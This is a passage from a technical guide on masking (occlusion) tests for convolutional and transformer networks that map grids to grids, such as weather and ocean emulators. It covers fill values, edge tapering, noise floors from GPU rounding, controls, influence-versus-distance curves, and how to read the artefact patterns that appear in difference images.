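Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which applies the mask at every layer of a convolutional network. Before each convolution, the method discards the values in the masked region and fills a band along its edge with averages of the neighbouring cells. After the convolution, an output cell counts as missing only if every cell under the kernel was missing. A masked region 11 cells wide therefore shrinks by two cells at each 3×3 layer and disappears at the sixth.

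The ResNet-50's average accuracy rose to 58% with squares removed at random and, as expected, to only 48% with the most important squares removed first. The network did not need retraining. The calculation never uses the original data in the hole, but the surroundings partly fill it in, so, as with inpainting, a region that its neighbours predict well may produce little change.

### What carries over to grid-to-grid networks

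All of these masking experiments on images used classifiers, so it is largely untested whether their findings apply to networks that return a grid. The basic cause should be the same, because a convolution reacts to an abrupt edge or an extreme value in the same way whatever the later layers do with the result. The measured sizes don't apply, because Jain and colleagues removed a quarter or a half of each image, whereas an 11 by 11 patch covers 1.4% of a 70 by 125 grid. A small patch may still be harmful, since Decker and colleagues found that the ResNet-50's probabilities were least reliable when only a small part of the image was masked.

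A classifier typically averages over the whole image before assigning a label, so an artefact anywhere can affect that label. But in a purely convolutional grid-to-grid network, an odd fill value can produce a false response only at output cells whose receptive fields include the patch.

The remedies need more caution than the diagnosis:

- Retraining with masks should work on grids too, but Jain and colleagues note that it produces a different network. Its dependence on distant input may not be the same as the original's.
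- MCal has no direct equivalent for a temperature map. A version that fitted each output cell's masked value to its intact value could also remove the real response that the tester wants to measure.
- Decker and colleagues extended their own correction to regression on two tabular data sets. It requires a network that outputs probabilities, and many forecast networks give a single value per cell.
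- Layer masking would need new rules for upsampling and Fourier layers.
- Dropping tiles from a weather transformer would leave the far field intact. But attention weights add up to one, so those on the remaining tiles would grow, and distant outputs might shift slightly even if the dropped tile held nothing useful.

### Hard and tapered edges

A hard-edged patch replaces only the input inside its boundary, which creates a jump at the boundary that activates edge-detecting kernels. Balasubramanian and Feizi show this in an early block of the ResNet-50, where a zero-filled square produced a bright line along its top edge. In a difference image, the same effect can appear as a ring around the patch.

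A tapered patch blends the two fields. If f is the fill value and G is a weight that falls from 1 at the centre of the patch to 0 outside it, the masked input is

x′ = (1 − G)x + Gf

In *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this method on a network that turns 68-by-270-pixel pictures into 16-by-64 maps, which they compared with brain activity in mice. Their G was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, and f was the average brightness inside the window. They chose this method as a precaution against sharp edges and did not measure how much it helped.

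A bell curve removes the data completely only at its centre. With a standard deviation of 4 cells, half of the original value remains 4.7 cells from the centre. A better mask has a flat core where G is 1, surrounded by a border a few cells wide where G falls smoothly to 0. The tester should measure distance from the outer edge of the border, since every cell inside that edge has changed.

The outline of the patch can also carry information. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a mask shaped like sunglasses helped a classifier predict "sunglasses". A patch that follows a coastline or an ocean current might have a similar effect, so a plain square or disc is safer.

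### Size and position

A very small patch may have no detectable effect on the output. In a network that halves the width and height of its grid four times by averaging, each coarse cell covers 16 by 16 original cells, so changing one original cell by a degree moves the coarse average by only 1/256 of a degree. If distant influence travels mainly through the coarse level, the patch should be about as wide as one coarse cell, which is 16 original cells here. It should also be wide enough to cover the feature of interest, such as a storm or a pool of warm water.

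A very large patch removes several things, and their effects can cancel. If a warm area raises a distant output by one degree and a cold area beside it lowers that output by the same amount, masking both leaves the output unchanged. A large patch also leaves less of the grid for the far field. Running the test at half and double the chosen width will reveal many of these problems.

The tester should choose the patch positions before looking at any difference images. They should include places where the tester has scientific reasons to expect a distant effect and places where they expect none, all well away from the grid edge. In networks that shrink the grid, shifting each patch by one cell is a quick way to check whether its alignment with the coarse cells affects the result. Masking several regions together is a separate experiment.

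### Variables and time steps

Masking one of the North Atlantic emulator's 36 months shows how the network responds to that month's values when the other 35 stay the same. Sea temperatures usually change slowly, so the other months contain much of the same information, and masking only one creates a sudden jump that would not occur in real water. Masking all 36 removes the region's whole recent history.

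Two toy networks that use only the last two months show how far the results can differ. The first extrapolates the trend, so it outputs twice the last month's value minus the previous month's. The second outputs the larger of the two values. Both months have an anomaly of 2, so both networks output 2 when nothing is masked. Masked values are replaced with zero.

| Months masked | Change in the extrapolating network | Change in the larger-value network |
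|---|---|---|
| Last month only | −4 | 0 |
| Month before only | +2 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

In the first network, masking one month changes the output more than masking both, because masking only one creates a false trend. In the second, masking either month alone changes nothing, since the other month provides the same value. A tester who masked the months one at a time would wrongly conclude that the second network ignores the region. In a linear network such as the first, the changes from masking each month separately add up to the change from masking both, but in a nonlinear network they may not.

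Masking some variables but not others can create impossible inputs. In the thunderstorm network of Metzl and colleagues, blanking only the satellite channels leaves lightning without a cloud. Blanking only the lightning count gives a realistic input, because clouds without lightning are common. Channels that never change, such as elevation or a land-sea map, should normally stay as they are, because altering them amounts to moving the patch to another place.

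### Paired perturbations

A small smooth bump, added to the data instead of replacing them, keeps the input close to the training data. Let b be the bump's shape and ε its height. Running the network on x + εb and on x − εb gives two difference images, D₊ and D₋, each measured against the intact output. Two combinations of them are useful:

- (D₊ − D₋)/2, the half-difference, contains the part of the response that changes sign with the bump.
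- (D₊ + D₋)/2, the half-sum, contains the part that stays the same.

If the output at some cell changes by 2ε + 3ε², then with ε = 0.1 the positive bump changes it by 0.23 and the negative one by −0.17. Half the difference between these is 0.20, which is the proportional response, 2ε. The squared term cancels because it is the same for both signs, as do all other even-order terms and any artefact that is identical for both bumps. Cubic and other odd-order terms remain. Halving ε is a good check, because the half-difference should also halve if the response is nearly proportional, while a cubic term would shrink by a factor of eight.

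The half-sum also matters, because the half-difference can be zero even when the output depends on the patch. This happens when the output depends on the size of an anomaly but not its sign, since equal bumps up and down from normal then produce the same change.

A bump of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations is a reasonable start. With a much smaller bump, the distant change may fall below the noise floor, and with a much larger one, the input may no longer resemble the training data.

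### A default recipe

1. Fill the patch with the same region from about 20 other cases at the same time of year. These are real values, and d is unlikely to be small in all of them.
2. Repeat with the long-term mean, using only cases in which the region is at least one standard deviation from normal. This shows what would happen if the region were normal and avoids the trap of changing almost nothing.
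3. Make the patch a square or disc about as wide as the feature of interest or one coarse cell, whichever is larger. Then try half and double that width, to catch weak signals and cancelling effects.
4. Add a border of three to five cells in which the fill blends into the data, so that the test measures the region's content more than its edge.
5. Mask all time steps and all changing variables first, because the remaining ones could otherwise supply the same information. Mask subsets only after finding a response.
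6. Follow up with positive and negative bumps, at two heights. They keep the input realistic, and a distant response that appears with them as well as with the fills is unlikely to be an artefact of one fill value.
7. Report the size of d for every difference image, since a small output change means little without knowing how much the input changed.

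## Running the test and measuring influence against distance

One difference image shows the effect of one patch in one case. To measure how influence fades with distance, the tester repeats the run over many cases and several patch positions, then reduces the images to a curve and a few summary numbers.

### The procedure

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its stored averages. Turn on the software's deterministic settings and turn off reduced precision.
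2. Choose a case. Set the random seed and run the intact input, then reset the seed to the same value and run the intact input again. The difference between the two outputs is a first estimate of the noise floor.
3. Reset the seed, put the fill value in the patch and run the masked input.
4. Subtract the first intact output from the masked output to get the difference image D.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every fill and patch position, and steps 2 to 4 for every case.
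6. Group the output cells into bins by their distance from the patch, and average the absolute change |D| in each bin.
7. For each bin and patch position, report the median over the cases and the spread, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The seed matters for networks that draw random numbers while they run, as some weather models do to produce a range of possible forecasts. If the tester sets the seed only once, the second run draws different numbers and its output changes for reasons unrelated to the patch. *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in the manual for the neural-network library PyTorch, notes that resetting the seed between calls gives identical results. It also warns about an optional feature of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines for its graphics processors (GPUs). The feature times several convolution algorithms and keeps the fastest, and its choice can differ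 the next time the program starts. Turning it off and doing all the runs in one session is safest.

According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), the same calculation can give slightly different results when run alone than when run as part of a batch. A tester who runs 50 masked inputs together should therefore include an intact copy of the input in the same batch and subtract its output from the others.

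With C cases, P patch positions and M fills per position, the test takes C × (2 + P × M) forward passes. Twenty cases, ten positions and twenty fills take 20 × 202 = 4,040 passes, or about seven minutes at 0.1 seconds per pass. Masking every cell of one channel on a 70 by 125 grid, one at a time, with one fill and the same twenty cases, would take 175,040 passes and nearly five hours.

On a global grid, the tester should measure distance along the Earth's surface and weight each cell by its area, because cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. If the input and output grids cover different areas, the same cell number can refer to different places, so the tester should use physical coordinates to measure distance.

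The median stops one extreme case, such as a month with a record warm pool in the patch, from determining the whole curve. But the tester should keep the patch positions separate, because if only one position in ten has a distant effect, a median over all ten will mostly reflect the other nine.

### The influence curve and its summary numbers

Let rᵢ be the distance of output cell i from the patch and wᵢ its area weight, which is 1 on a grid of equal cells. Three quantities summarise a difference image:

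- **The influence curve** is the average change per cell in each distance bin, Σ wᵢ|Dᵢ| / Σ wᵢ, with both sums taken over the cells in that bin.
- **The share of change beyond distance R** is S(R), the sum of wᵢ|Dᵢ| over cells with rᵢ > R, divided by the same sum over all cells.
- **The 95% radius**, R₉₅, is the smallest distance R for which S(R) is at most 0.05.

The curve describes a typical cell at each distance, while the other two describe the total, so they can give very different impressions. In this invented example, an 11 by 11 patch lies in the middle of a 70 by 125 grid. Distance is the number of cells from the patch's edge, with a diagonal step counting as one.

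| Distance from patch (cells) | Output cells | Average change (°C) | Summed change | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inside the patch) | 121 | 0.50 | 60.5 | 15% |
| 1–5 | 320 | 0.20 | 64.0 | 16% |
| 6–15 | 1,240 | 0.05 | 62.0 | 16% |
| 16 or more | 7,069 | 0.03 | 212.1 | 53% |

A cell in the outermost bin changes about a seventeenth as much as a cell inside the patch. But the outermost bin has 58 times as many cells as the patch, so it accounts for more than half of the total change. If the change is even within each bin, R₉₅ is 53 cells, and the grid ends 57 cells from the patch. If the outermost bin didn't change at all, R₉₅ would be 14 cells.

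Both numbers are correct, but someone who reads only "53% of the influence comes from beyond 15 cells" would picture a much stronger distant effect than 0.03°C. Squaring the changes before adding them gives more weight to the larger ones and cuts the distant share from 53% to 12%. A report should therefore give the curve along with the shares and state whether the shares use absolute or squared changes.

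Averaging over a bin can also hide an effect. Suppose a patch changes the output by 0.5°C in a distant region of 50 cells and nowhere else in the outermost bin. The bin average is then less than 0.004°C, even though a teleconnection might look just like this. Recording the largest change in each bin and keeping the images reduces the risk of missing such an effect.

### Where the noise floor comes from

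Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, the usual number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

A GPU divides long sums among many threads. If the threads add their parts to a shared total as they finish, the order can change from run to run, which can change the last digits of the result. NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends*, part of the cuDNN documentation, lists the routines with this behavior. Most belong to the backward pass, which computes gradients, so a masking test rarely calls them. Transposed convolutions, which many U-Nets use to enlarge the grid, are an exception because their forward pass can use one of the listed backward routines. NVIDIA also doesn't guarantee identical digits across GPU generations, so the intact and masked runs should use the same hardware.

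Some convolution algorithms spread rounding errors across the grid. ManagedCuda's *Enum cudnnConvolutionFwdAlgo*, which documents a third-party interface to cuDNN, lists a method based on the fast Fourier transform and a variant that works in tiles of 32 by 32 cells. NVIDIA's *cuDNN Release Notes* also mention Fourier algorithms, along with a method called Winograd, which transforms much smaller tiles. A Fourier method works like the Fourier layers described earlier, with the transformed kernel in place of the learned numbers. In exact arithmetic, it gives the same result as sliding the kernel across the grid. But masking a patch changes the rounding error in every wave, and converting back spreads those errors over the whole grid or tile, including cells outside the receptive field.

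Running the intact input twice doesn't reveal this kind of noise, because the algorithm rounds the same input the same way each time. The two outputs can match exactly even though the masked input produces different rounding errors everywhere.

Low-precision formats cause larger errors. The gap between neighbouring numbers depends on how many binary digits the format stores:

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap near 300 |
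|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 52 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Single precision | 23 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00003 |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Half precision (FP16) | 10 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.008 | 2 |

TF32 is easy to overlook because the data stay in single precision and only the multiplications use fewer digits. PyTorch enables it by default for convolutions on NVIDIA GPUs of the Ampere generation and later. If the input is in kelvins, a bump of 0.05 K on a value of 300 K will usually vanish in the first convolution. Standardising the inputs avoids this, but a weak distant influence can still vanish in a later layer. According to PyTorch's documentation, AMD's MI200 processor also has half-precision instructions that replace numbers below the format's normal range (about 0.00006) with zero.

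Rounding can also enlarge a small influence. Suppose the values in a distant region are all just above 1, and masking changes each by 0.0001. If the representable numbers there are 0.001 apart, about nine cells in ten will round to the same number as before, and the rest will change by 0.001. A weak, smooth response then looks like isolated specks on a blank background.

### Numerical noise in weather models

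Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found noise of this kind in working forecast models. They ran small ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and measured how far the forecast winds diverged. The starting differences were a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In four of the six AI models they tested on GPUs, the difference map after 12 hours showed noise spread fairly evenly. In a masking test, a tester could easily mistake such a map for a worldwide response to the patch.

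Running the forecasts on CPUs removed the noise in two of these models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. In GraphCast, it reduced the differences by a factor of about five, and the fourth model, GenCast, ran only on GPUs. The noise had almost no visible effect on the forecasts themselves and showed clearly only when Selz and Craig subtracted one forecast from another, as a masking test does. They think reduced precision and run-to-run variation are the likely causes, but did not separate the two.

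Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the precision directly in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They added small, smooth random perturbations to the starting states of Pangu-Weather, a transformer that forecasts global weather, and ran most of their experiments in full single precision. When they switched to TF32, the differences between forecasts grew noticeably more, which they attribute to rounding errors that depend on the atmospheric state and act as extra perturbations at each step. Selz and Craig had found no difference between GPU and CPU runs of the same model, which suggests that precision matters more here than the type of processor.

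These experiments followed forecasts over many steps, with each output becoming the next input, so the noise had time to grow. A single-step test should be less affected by this noise. If the tester runs several steps, they need to measure the noise floor after the same number of steps as the difference image.

### Measuring the floor

In a network with a limited receptive field, the true change outside that field is exactly zero, so any nonzero values of D there are noise, including rounding errors that don't show up in repeated intact runs. A network with global reach has no cells outside its receptive field, so the tester can instead rerun a few cases in double precision, which will shrink rounding errors by a factor of several hundred million but barely change a real response.

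The floor matters more when the response is small. If the output is in kelvins near 300 K, rounding might contribute 0.00003 K per cell. Over the 7,069 outermost cells of the invented example, that adds up to about 0.2, which is negligible beside the 186.5 from the three inner bins. Suppose a much smaller bump makes all the inner changes a thousand times smaller, and the outermost cells don't respond at all. Rounding errors in those outermost cells would still make up 53% of the total, the same share as the apparent distant effect in the table.

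### Controls

The simplest control is a mask that changes nothing. The tester runs the whole procedure with the original data as the fill. D should then be zero, or no larger than the difference between two intact runs. Unlike repeating the intact run, this also tests the masking code, which might convert the data to another format or write one channel's values into another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran an equivalent check on Pangu-Weather with perturbations of size zero, and the differences between their forecasts stayed at zero.

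A second control is to run the test on the same architecture with random weights, which shows how much of the pattern comes from the architecture and the method. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Sondak and Protopapas (2021) did this in *Convolutional Neural Network Models and Interpretability for the Anisotropic Reynolds Stress Tensor*, using a one-dimensional network that predicts turbulent stress at every height in a channel from the velocity-gradient profile. The untrained network's map differed clearly from the trained network's, and they concluded that the trained pattern was not merely an artefact of masking.

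They show only one untrained network, but random weights vary, so about ten would be a better comparison. Untrained outputs can also be much larger or smaller than trained ones, so comparing S(R) and R₉₅ is fairer than comparing the raw changes. If the trained network's distant share is no larger than that of the untrained ones, the test gives no evidence that training strengthened the distant dependence.

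Neither control shows that the test would detect a distant dependence if there were one. For that, the tester can plant one in the training data:

1. Choose a patch A and a distant region B within the network's reach.
2. In each training case, draw a random number m with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Add m to the input throughout A and 0.5m to the correct answer throughout B.
3. Train a new copy of the network on these data.
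4. Replace the data in A with the same data without m. The output in B should change by about −0.5m.
5. Repeat with weaker links, such as 0.1m, until the test no longer finds them.

Because m is random, the network can't infer it from anything outside A. Region B should contain many cells, since a link to one cell in 8,750 would affect the average error so little that the network might not learn it. If the test finds nothing, the error in B shows whether the network or the test failed. A network that has learned the link perfectly will have a mean squared error in B 0.25 lower than one that ignores m, so if the error is that low and D is still blank, the test failed.

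Another version takes less compute because it needs no training. The tester adds half of A's average value to the original network's output in B and runs the test on this modified output. This checks the masking code, the bins and the noise threshold, but not whether the architecture can learn a distant link.

### Change in output and change in error

A little algebra shows what the error scores described earlier measure. If e is the forecast's error at a cell before masking, the error afterwards is e + D, and the squared error changes by

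(e + D)² − e² = D² + 2eD

The score therefore depends on how good the forecast already was. Suppose masking raises the output by 0.1 at two cells. Where the forecast was perfect, the squared error rises by 0.01. Where it was already 1 too high, the squared error rises by 0.21. The output changed by the same amount at both cells, but the score is 21 times as large at the second.

The four-zone test in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* used a U-Net that predicts the friction of blood on the wall of a brain aneurysm from a map of blood speed. Masking the lower-right zone raised the error most. The predicted stretch of wall covers nearly the same part of the map, so we would expect this result if the network relied mainly on nearby input. The score can't show whether the network also relies on distant input, because averaging the error over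 the whole output discards the location of each change.

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues slid a window of 50 entries along the input profile, set the velocity gradients inside it to zero and recorded the absolute change in loss at each window position. One version of their score uses the loss over the whole output. It was highest near the channel wall, where they expected the most important physics. The other version scores each output entry separately, which produces a matrix with input position along one axis and output position along the other. They saw changes away from the masked positions and concluded that the network had learned non-local relationships.

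Such a matrix resembles the dependence matrix, but each entry is |D² + 2eD| instead of D, and the absolute value makes an improvement look the same as a deterioration. Saving D as well would require no extra runs, and averaging |D| over entries at equal distances from the window would give an influence curve. The curve could also be checked against the architecture. The network's kernels are 3, 11, 31, 41 and 41 entries wide, so its convolutions reach 61 entries to either side. A response beyond that distance would point to batch normalisation in training mode or a mistake in the code.

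The window also has to be small compared with the profile. For the main channel flow, the profile had 256 points and the window covered about a fifth of them. For one of the other flows, the simulation supplied only 64 points, so a 50-entry window covered most of the profile, and the resulting matrix is of little use for measuring influence against distance.

Error and output scores are most useful together. If a network minimises mean squared error perfectly, its remaining errors are uncorrelated with anything computed from the input, including D. The term 2eD then averages to zero over many new cases, and the average rise in squared error equals the average of D². Real networks only approximate this, so the two averages can differ. If masking a distant patch gives a large average D² but no rise in error, the network responds to the patch, but the response doesn't improve its forecasts.

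## Reading the difference image

The influence curve averages over all cells at the same distance, so it can't distinguish a faint ring from a single strong spot. To tell them apart, the tester has to look at the difference image, and what they see depends a good deal on how they draw it.

### Setting up the display

Cells that didn't change should have a neutral colour. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) recommends a diverging colour map for data centred on zero. Such a map has a different hue on each side of its midpoint, but plotting software doesn't always put that midpoint at zero. The Python plotting library Matplotlib spreads the colours evenly between a lower and an upper limit by default, according to the manual page *Colormap Normalization*. If those limits are the lowest and highest changes, −1°C and +0.2°C, a map with white at its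 midpoint and red at its upper end puts white at −0.4°C. Cells that didn't change then appear two thirds of the way from white to full red.

Matplotlib's centred option puts zero at the middle of the colour scale, but it takes its limits from the largest change in the data. If each panel has its own limits, a panel of pure rounding noise looks as vivid as one with a strong response. The tester should set the same limits by hand for every panel and include the colour bar.

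Rainbow colour maps are a poor choice. Crameri and colleagues explain that these maps create false boundaries in some parts of the range and hide small variations in others, and that the visual error can exceed 7% of the displayed range. Many of the roughly 8% of men with a colour-vision deficiency cannot read maps that pair red with green.

Even a good colour map hides weak responses if the scale is linear. Suppose the largest change is 1°C, at the patch, and a distant region changes by 0.005°C. A map with 256 colours from −1 to +1°C has steps of about 0.008°C, so the distant change is smaller than one step and looks like zero. Much larger responses can also be hard to see. In one of Matplotlib's examples, a dip about an eighth as large as the neighbouring peak is almost invisible on a linear scale.

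A symmetric logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten an equal share of the colour bar, for both positive and negative changes. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the scale is linear in a small range around zero. If this range is ±0.001°C and each half of it takes up as much of the colour bar as one factor of ten, a change of 0.005°C appears a little over two fifths of the way from white to full colour. The linear range should extend at least to the noise floor, or rounding errors will look like a response.

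The logarithmic view exaggerates weak changes as much as the linear view hides them, so a report should print the two side by side. Three more additions help:

- Give cells where D is exactly zero their own colour, such as grey. An exact zero often means that no route connects the patch to that cell, whereas a tiny change means that one does.
- Draw the outer edge of the patch, the limit set by the receptive field and the edge of the domain of dependence.
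- Turn off any smoothing between cells, which blurs exact zeros and can erase a checkerboard.

### A catalogue of patterns

| Pattern | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Change only inside the patch | The network copies its input forward or works cell by cell | Compare D with the input change d |
| Ring around the patch's edge | Spill-over between neighbouring cells, or a response to the artificial edge | Taper the edge |
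| Halo that fades smoothly | More routes from nearby cells, or real local transport | Compare with untrained networks and with the wind or current |
| Sharp square cut-off | Receptive field limit, or tile boundaries in a transformer | Shift the patch |
| Faint offset over the whole grid | Normalisation or global pooling | Reuse the averages from the intact run |
| Checkerboard or regular lines | Strides, upsampling or tiles | Look for spikes in the power spectrum |
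| Compact distant spot | A learned dependence, normalisation or an edge effect | Repeat with other cases, fills and patch positions |
| Speckle | Rounding | Rerun in double precision |

One image often contains several of these patterns. Changes along the grid edge or on the opposite side of the grid usually come from padding, which the next section covers.

### Changes in and around the patch

A change confined to the patch can mean that the network merely copies its input to its output. Many forecast networks predict how much each cell will change and add that to the current map. Masking then changes the output inside the patch by d, the fill value minus the original data, even if the learned part doesn't use the patch. If D equals d there, copying explains the whole change.

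The tester should also check that the change is confined to the disturbed region. *Geometric Collapse* (2026), a study of networks that estimate depth from photographs, does this by pasting the undisturbed output back into that region and calling any remaining error "global spillover". In a difference image, this means setting D to zero inside the patch and redrawing the rest with narrower limits.

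A ring can appear because cells near the boundary use values from the other side, or because the fill creates an artificial edge. These two causes produce different patterns. Suppose every cell in a row holds 5, and the tester fills a patch five cells wide with zeros. The table shows the change from outside the patch to its centre for two kernels. One averages three neighbouring cells, and the other has weights (−1, 2, −1) and responds to edges.

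| | Two cells outside | One cell outside | First cell inside | Second cell inside | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input change d | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Output change, averaging kernel | 0 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −5 | −5 |
| Output change, edge kernel | 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Spill-over appears as a filled shape with soft sides, while an edge response appears as a double line of opposite signs around a blank centre. Tapering the edges of the patch helps tell them apart because it weakens the edge response. If d, the change in the input, falls from 0 to −5 in steps of 1 instead of all at once, the edge kernel's largest response drops from 5 to 1, while the averaging kernel still gives −5 in the flat core.

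Xu and colleagues attribute the thin rim in their difference image to nearby pixels. A tapered patch would show how much of the rim was a response to the edge.

The bell curve described earlier would produce a smooth halo, since nearby cells have more routes to the output. The halo's width is a poor guide to the size of the receptive field. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, fitted bell curves to the average gradients of trained image classifiers. ResNet-50's receptive field is 427 pixels wide and ResNet-152's is 1,451, yet their fitted curves had almost the same standard deviation, at about 64 and 60 pixels.

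A halo can also reflect real transport, such as heat carried by a current. Over many cases, a halo made by the architecture should look much the same in every direction, while a response to transport should stretch downstream and change direction with the flow. A halo that looks the same in untrained networks is not evidence that the network learned anything about the flow.

### Square edges

On the logarithmic view, the halo of a purely convolutional network has a square outer edge, and the difference is exactly zero beyond it. The square is p + 2R cells wide, where p is the width of the patch and R is the number of cells the network reaches in each direction. For example, an 11-cell patch and a reach of 17 cells give a square 45 cells wide. If the change extends farther, the tester probably made a mistake in the calculation or forgot to count a layer.

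If the change has already faded to the noise floor just inside the receptive field's limit, the architecture probably isn't what stopped it. If the change is still strong there, the receptive field is cutting it off, and a network with a larger receptive field might respond farther away.

Transformers can produce squares for a different reason. In *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025) mapped the average gradients of a network that segments microscope images and combines attention with convolutions. On a logarithmic scale, the map had a clear square pattern because the network shrinks the image 16-fold and then enlarges it again. Although attention gave this network global reach, only the three central tiles had a large effect on the central pixel. When the patch shifts by a few cells, a receptive field limit moves with it, while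 tile boundaries stay in place.

### A faint change everywhere

If every output cell changes slightly, the likely cause is a normalisation or pooling layer. Buglakova and colleagues found this with instance normalisation, which computes a mean and standard deviation over the whole input grid even in evaluation mode. Instance normalisation left the effective receptive field of their U-Net unchanged but extended the full receptive field to the entire input.

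The change is often less uniform than the word "offset" suggests. Take a grid of 8,750 cells with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that masking replaces 100 cells holding 3 with zeros. The mean falls by 300/8,750, or 0.034, and the standard deviation falls to 0.947. After normalisation, a cell outside the patch that held x becomes (x + 0.034)/0.947. Its change depends on its own value:

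| Value of a distant cell | Value after normalisation, patch masked | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.08 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| +2 | 2.15 | +0.15 |

A pool of warm water on the far side of the grid therefore changes about four times as much as an average cell. On a map, this could easily look like a teleconnection. A quick check is to plot D against the intact output for all distant cells, because normalisation tends to arrange the points along a sloping line. Later layers blur this relationship, so a more reliable test is to save the means and standard deviations from the intact run and reuse them in the masked run. Any change that disappears came through the normalisation layers.

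Buglakova and colleagues used another test that needs no masking. They ran their networks on overlapping crops of an image and compared the outputs in the shared area, leaving out cells close enough to a crop's edge to be affected by it. The U-Net's outputs matched exactly with batch normalisation in evaluation mode, but differed with instance normalisation on each of three microscopy data sets.

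### Checkerboards and regular lines

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces a common checkerboard pattern to transposed convolutions. These enlarge a grid by spreading each coarse value over several fine cells. If the kernel's width isn't a multiple of the stride, the spread values overlap unevenly. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, cells alternate between one and two contributions along a row, and in two dimensions they receive one, two or four. If masking raises every coarse value by 0.01 and all the weights are 1, the fine cells rise by 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04 in a repeating pattern.

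The pattern can be much clearer in a difference image than in the forecast. Odena and colleagues point out that a layer can produce average colours by adding a learned constant, called a bias, so the pattern is strongest where colours are unusual. Subtracting one run from another removes the last layer's bias and leaves the uneven part.

The checkerboard appeared even before training, so running the same architecture with random weights is a good way to check whether the architecture causes it. In the same tests, the checkerboard disappeared when the network first resized the grid and then applied an ordinary convolution. The emulator that Xu and colleagues tested enlarges its grid this way, so a checkerboard there would probably have another cause.

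Strides also make a network more sensitive to some input cells than others. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in the gradients of ResNets and attributed it to kernels of odd width with a stride of 2. The first layer of the North Atlantic emulator has a 5×5 kernel with that stride, so along each axis, input cells alternate between contributing to three sums and two. In two dimensions, one cell can contribute to nine sums while its diagonal neighbour contributes to four. The result of a masking test can therefore depend on which cell the tester masks, though a single difference image won't necessarily show a checkerboard. Masking a patch several cells wide averages out most of the effect.

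In transformers, the equivalent is a set of lines spaced one tile apart. In *Overtone*, Mukhopadhyay, McCabe and colleagues (2025) found these lines in networks that simulate fluids and other physical systems. They used a power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation in a field occurs at each wavelength. Tiles 16 cells wide produced spikes at wavelengths of 16 cells and simple fractions of 16, such as 8. The errors built up when the network ran repeatedly, because the tile boundaries fell in the same places at every step.

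*Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) gives a way to measure tile artefacts. The researchers calculated a power ratio, dividing the power at the tile spacing of 4 cells by the average power at slightly longer wavelengths, and compared it with the ratio in a reference simulation. For air temperature near the surface, a network with a plain output stage produced a ratio 1.08 times the reference value after 6 hours and 2.56 times after 24. With a redesigned output stage, the ratio stayed within 5% of the reference. A tester can calculate the power ratio directly from D, and a value far above 1 suggests a tile artefact.

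A regular pattern in D doesn't rule out a real response. Averaging D over blocks as wide as the pattern's spacing removes most of the pattern and keeps the broader change.

On a global grid, the tester can also check the difference image D by rotating the input and the patch together in longitude. Any part of D that stays in place is tied to the network's computational mesh, or to the land if the land map wasn't rotated. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) applied the same kind of shift to the input of GraphCast, DeepMind's weather network. Most weather-related features inside the network should move with the weather, but some stayed fixed to the mesh.

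Such a pattern may affect the forecast's accuracy. When Gu and Last removed one of these features tied to the mesh, GraphCast's 48-hour error in the height of a mid-level pressure surface rose by 19%.

### Distant spots and speckle

A compact spot far from the patch, well above the noise floor and with little change in between, is the best candidate for a real distant dependence. It should appear with several fill values, survive a small shift of the patch, and recur in other cases, but disappear when the patch moves to an unrelated region. Correlating whole images is a poor way to check for recurrence because most cells are close to zero in both, and Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, warns that such cells can push a correlation upwards. Comparing the average change within the spot is safer. Fu also found that the centre of mass of a map with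 separate islands can land in the empty space between them, so it shouldn't be used to locate the response.

If the network forecasts in short steps, the tester can watch how the spot develops. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) added smooth local disturbances to a steady average state in Pangu-Weather and tracked the effects. The signals spread outwards in physically realistic ways, although the researchers had expected an immediate global response because nothing in the training prevented one. Five days after they added a weak heat source in the tropics, pressure-surface heights had risen slightly over the heating and fallen to the north. By day 20, a chain of alternating highs and lows extended far downstream. A distant spot that belongs to a chain like this is much more convincing than one that appears in the first six hours. The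 tester can't make this check on a network that forecasts a month ahead in one step, because there are no intermediate states to examine.

Speckle consists of isolated cells with changes of both signs and no regular spacing. In single precision, an output near 300 K can change only in steps of about 0.00003 K, so listing the distinct values of D shows whether the changes are as small as the number format allows. A weak real response can look the same at that limit, so the rerun in double precision is needed to tell them apart.

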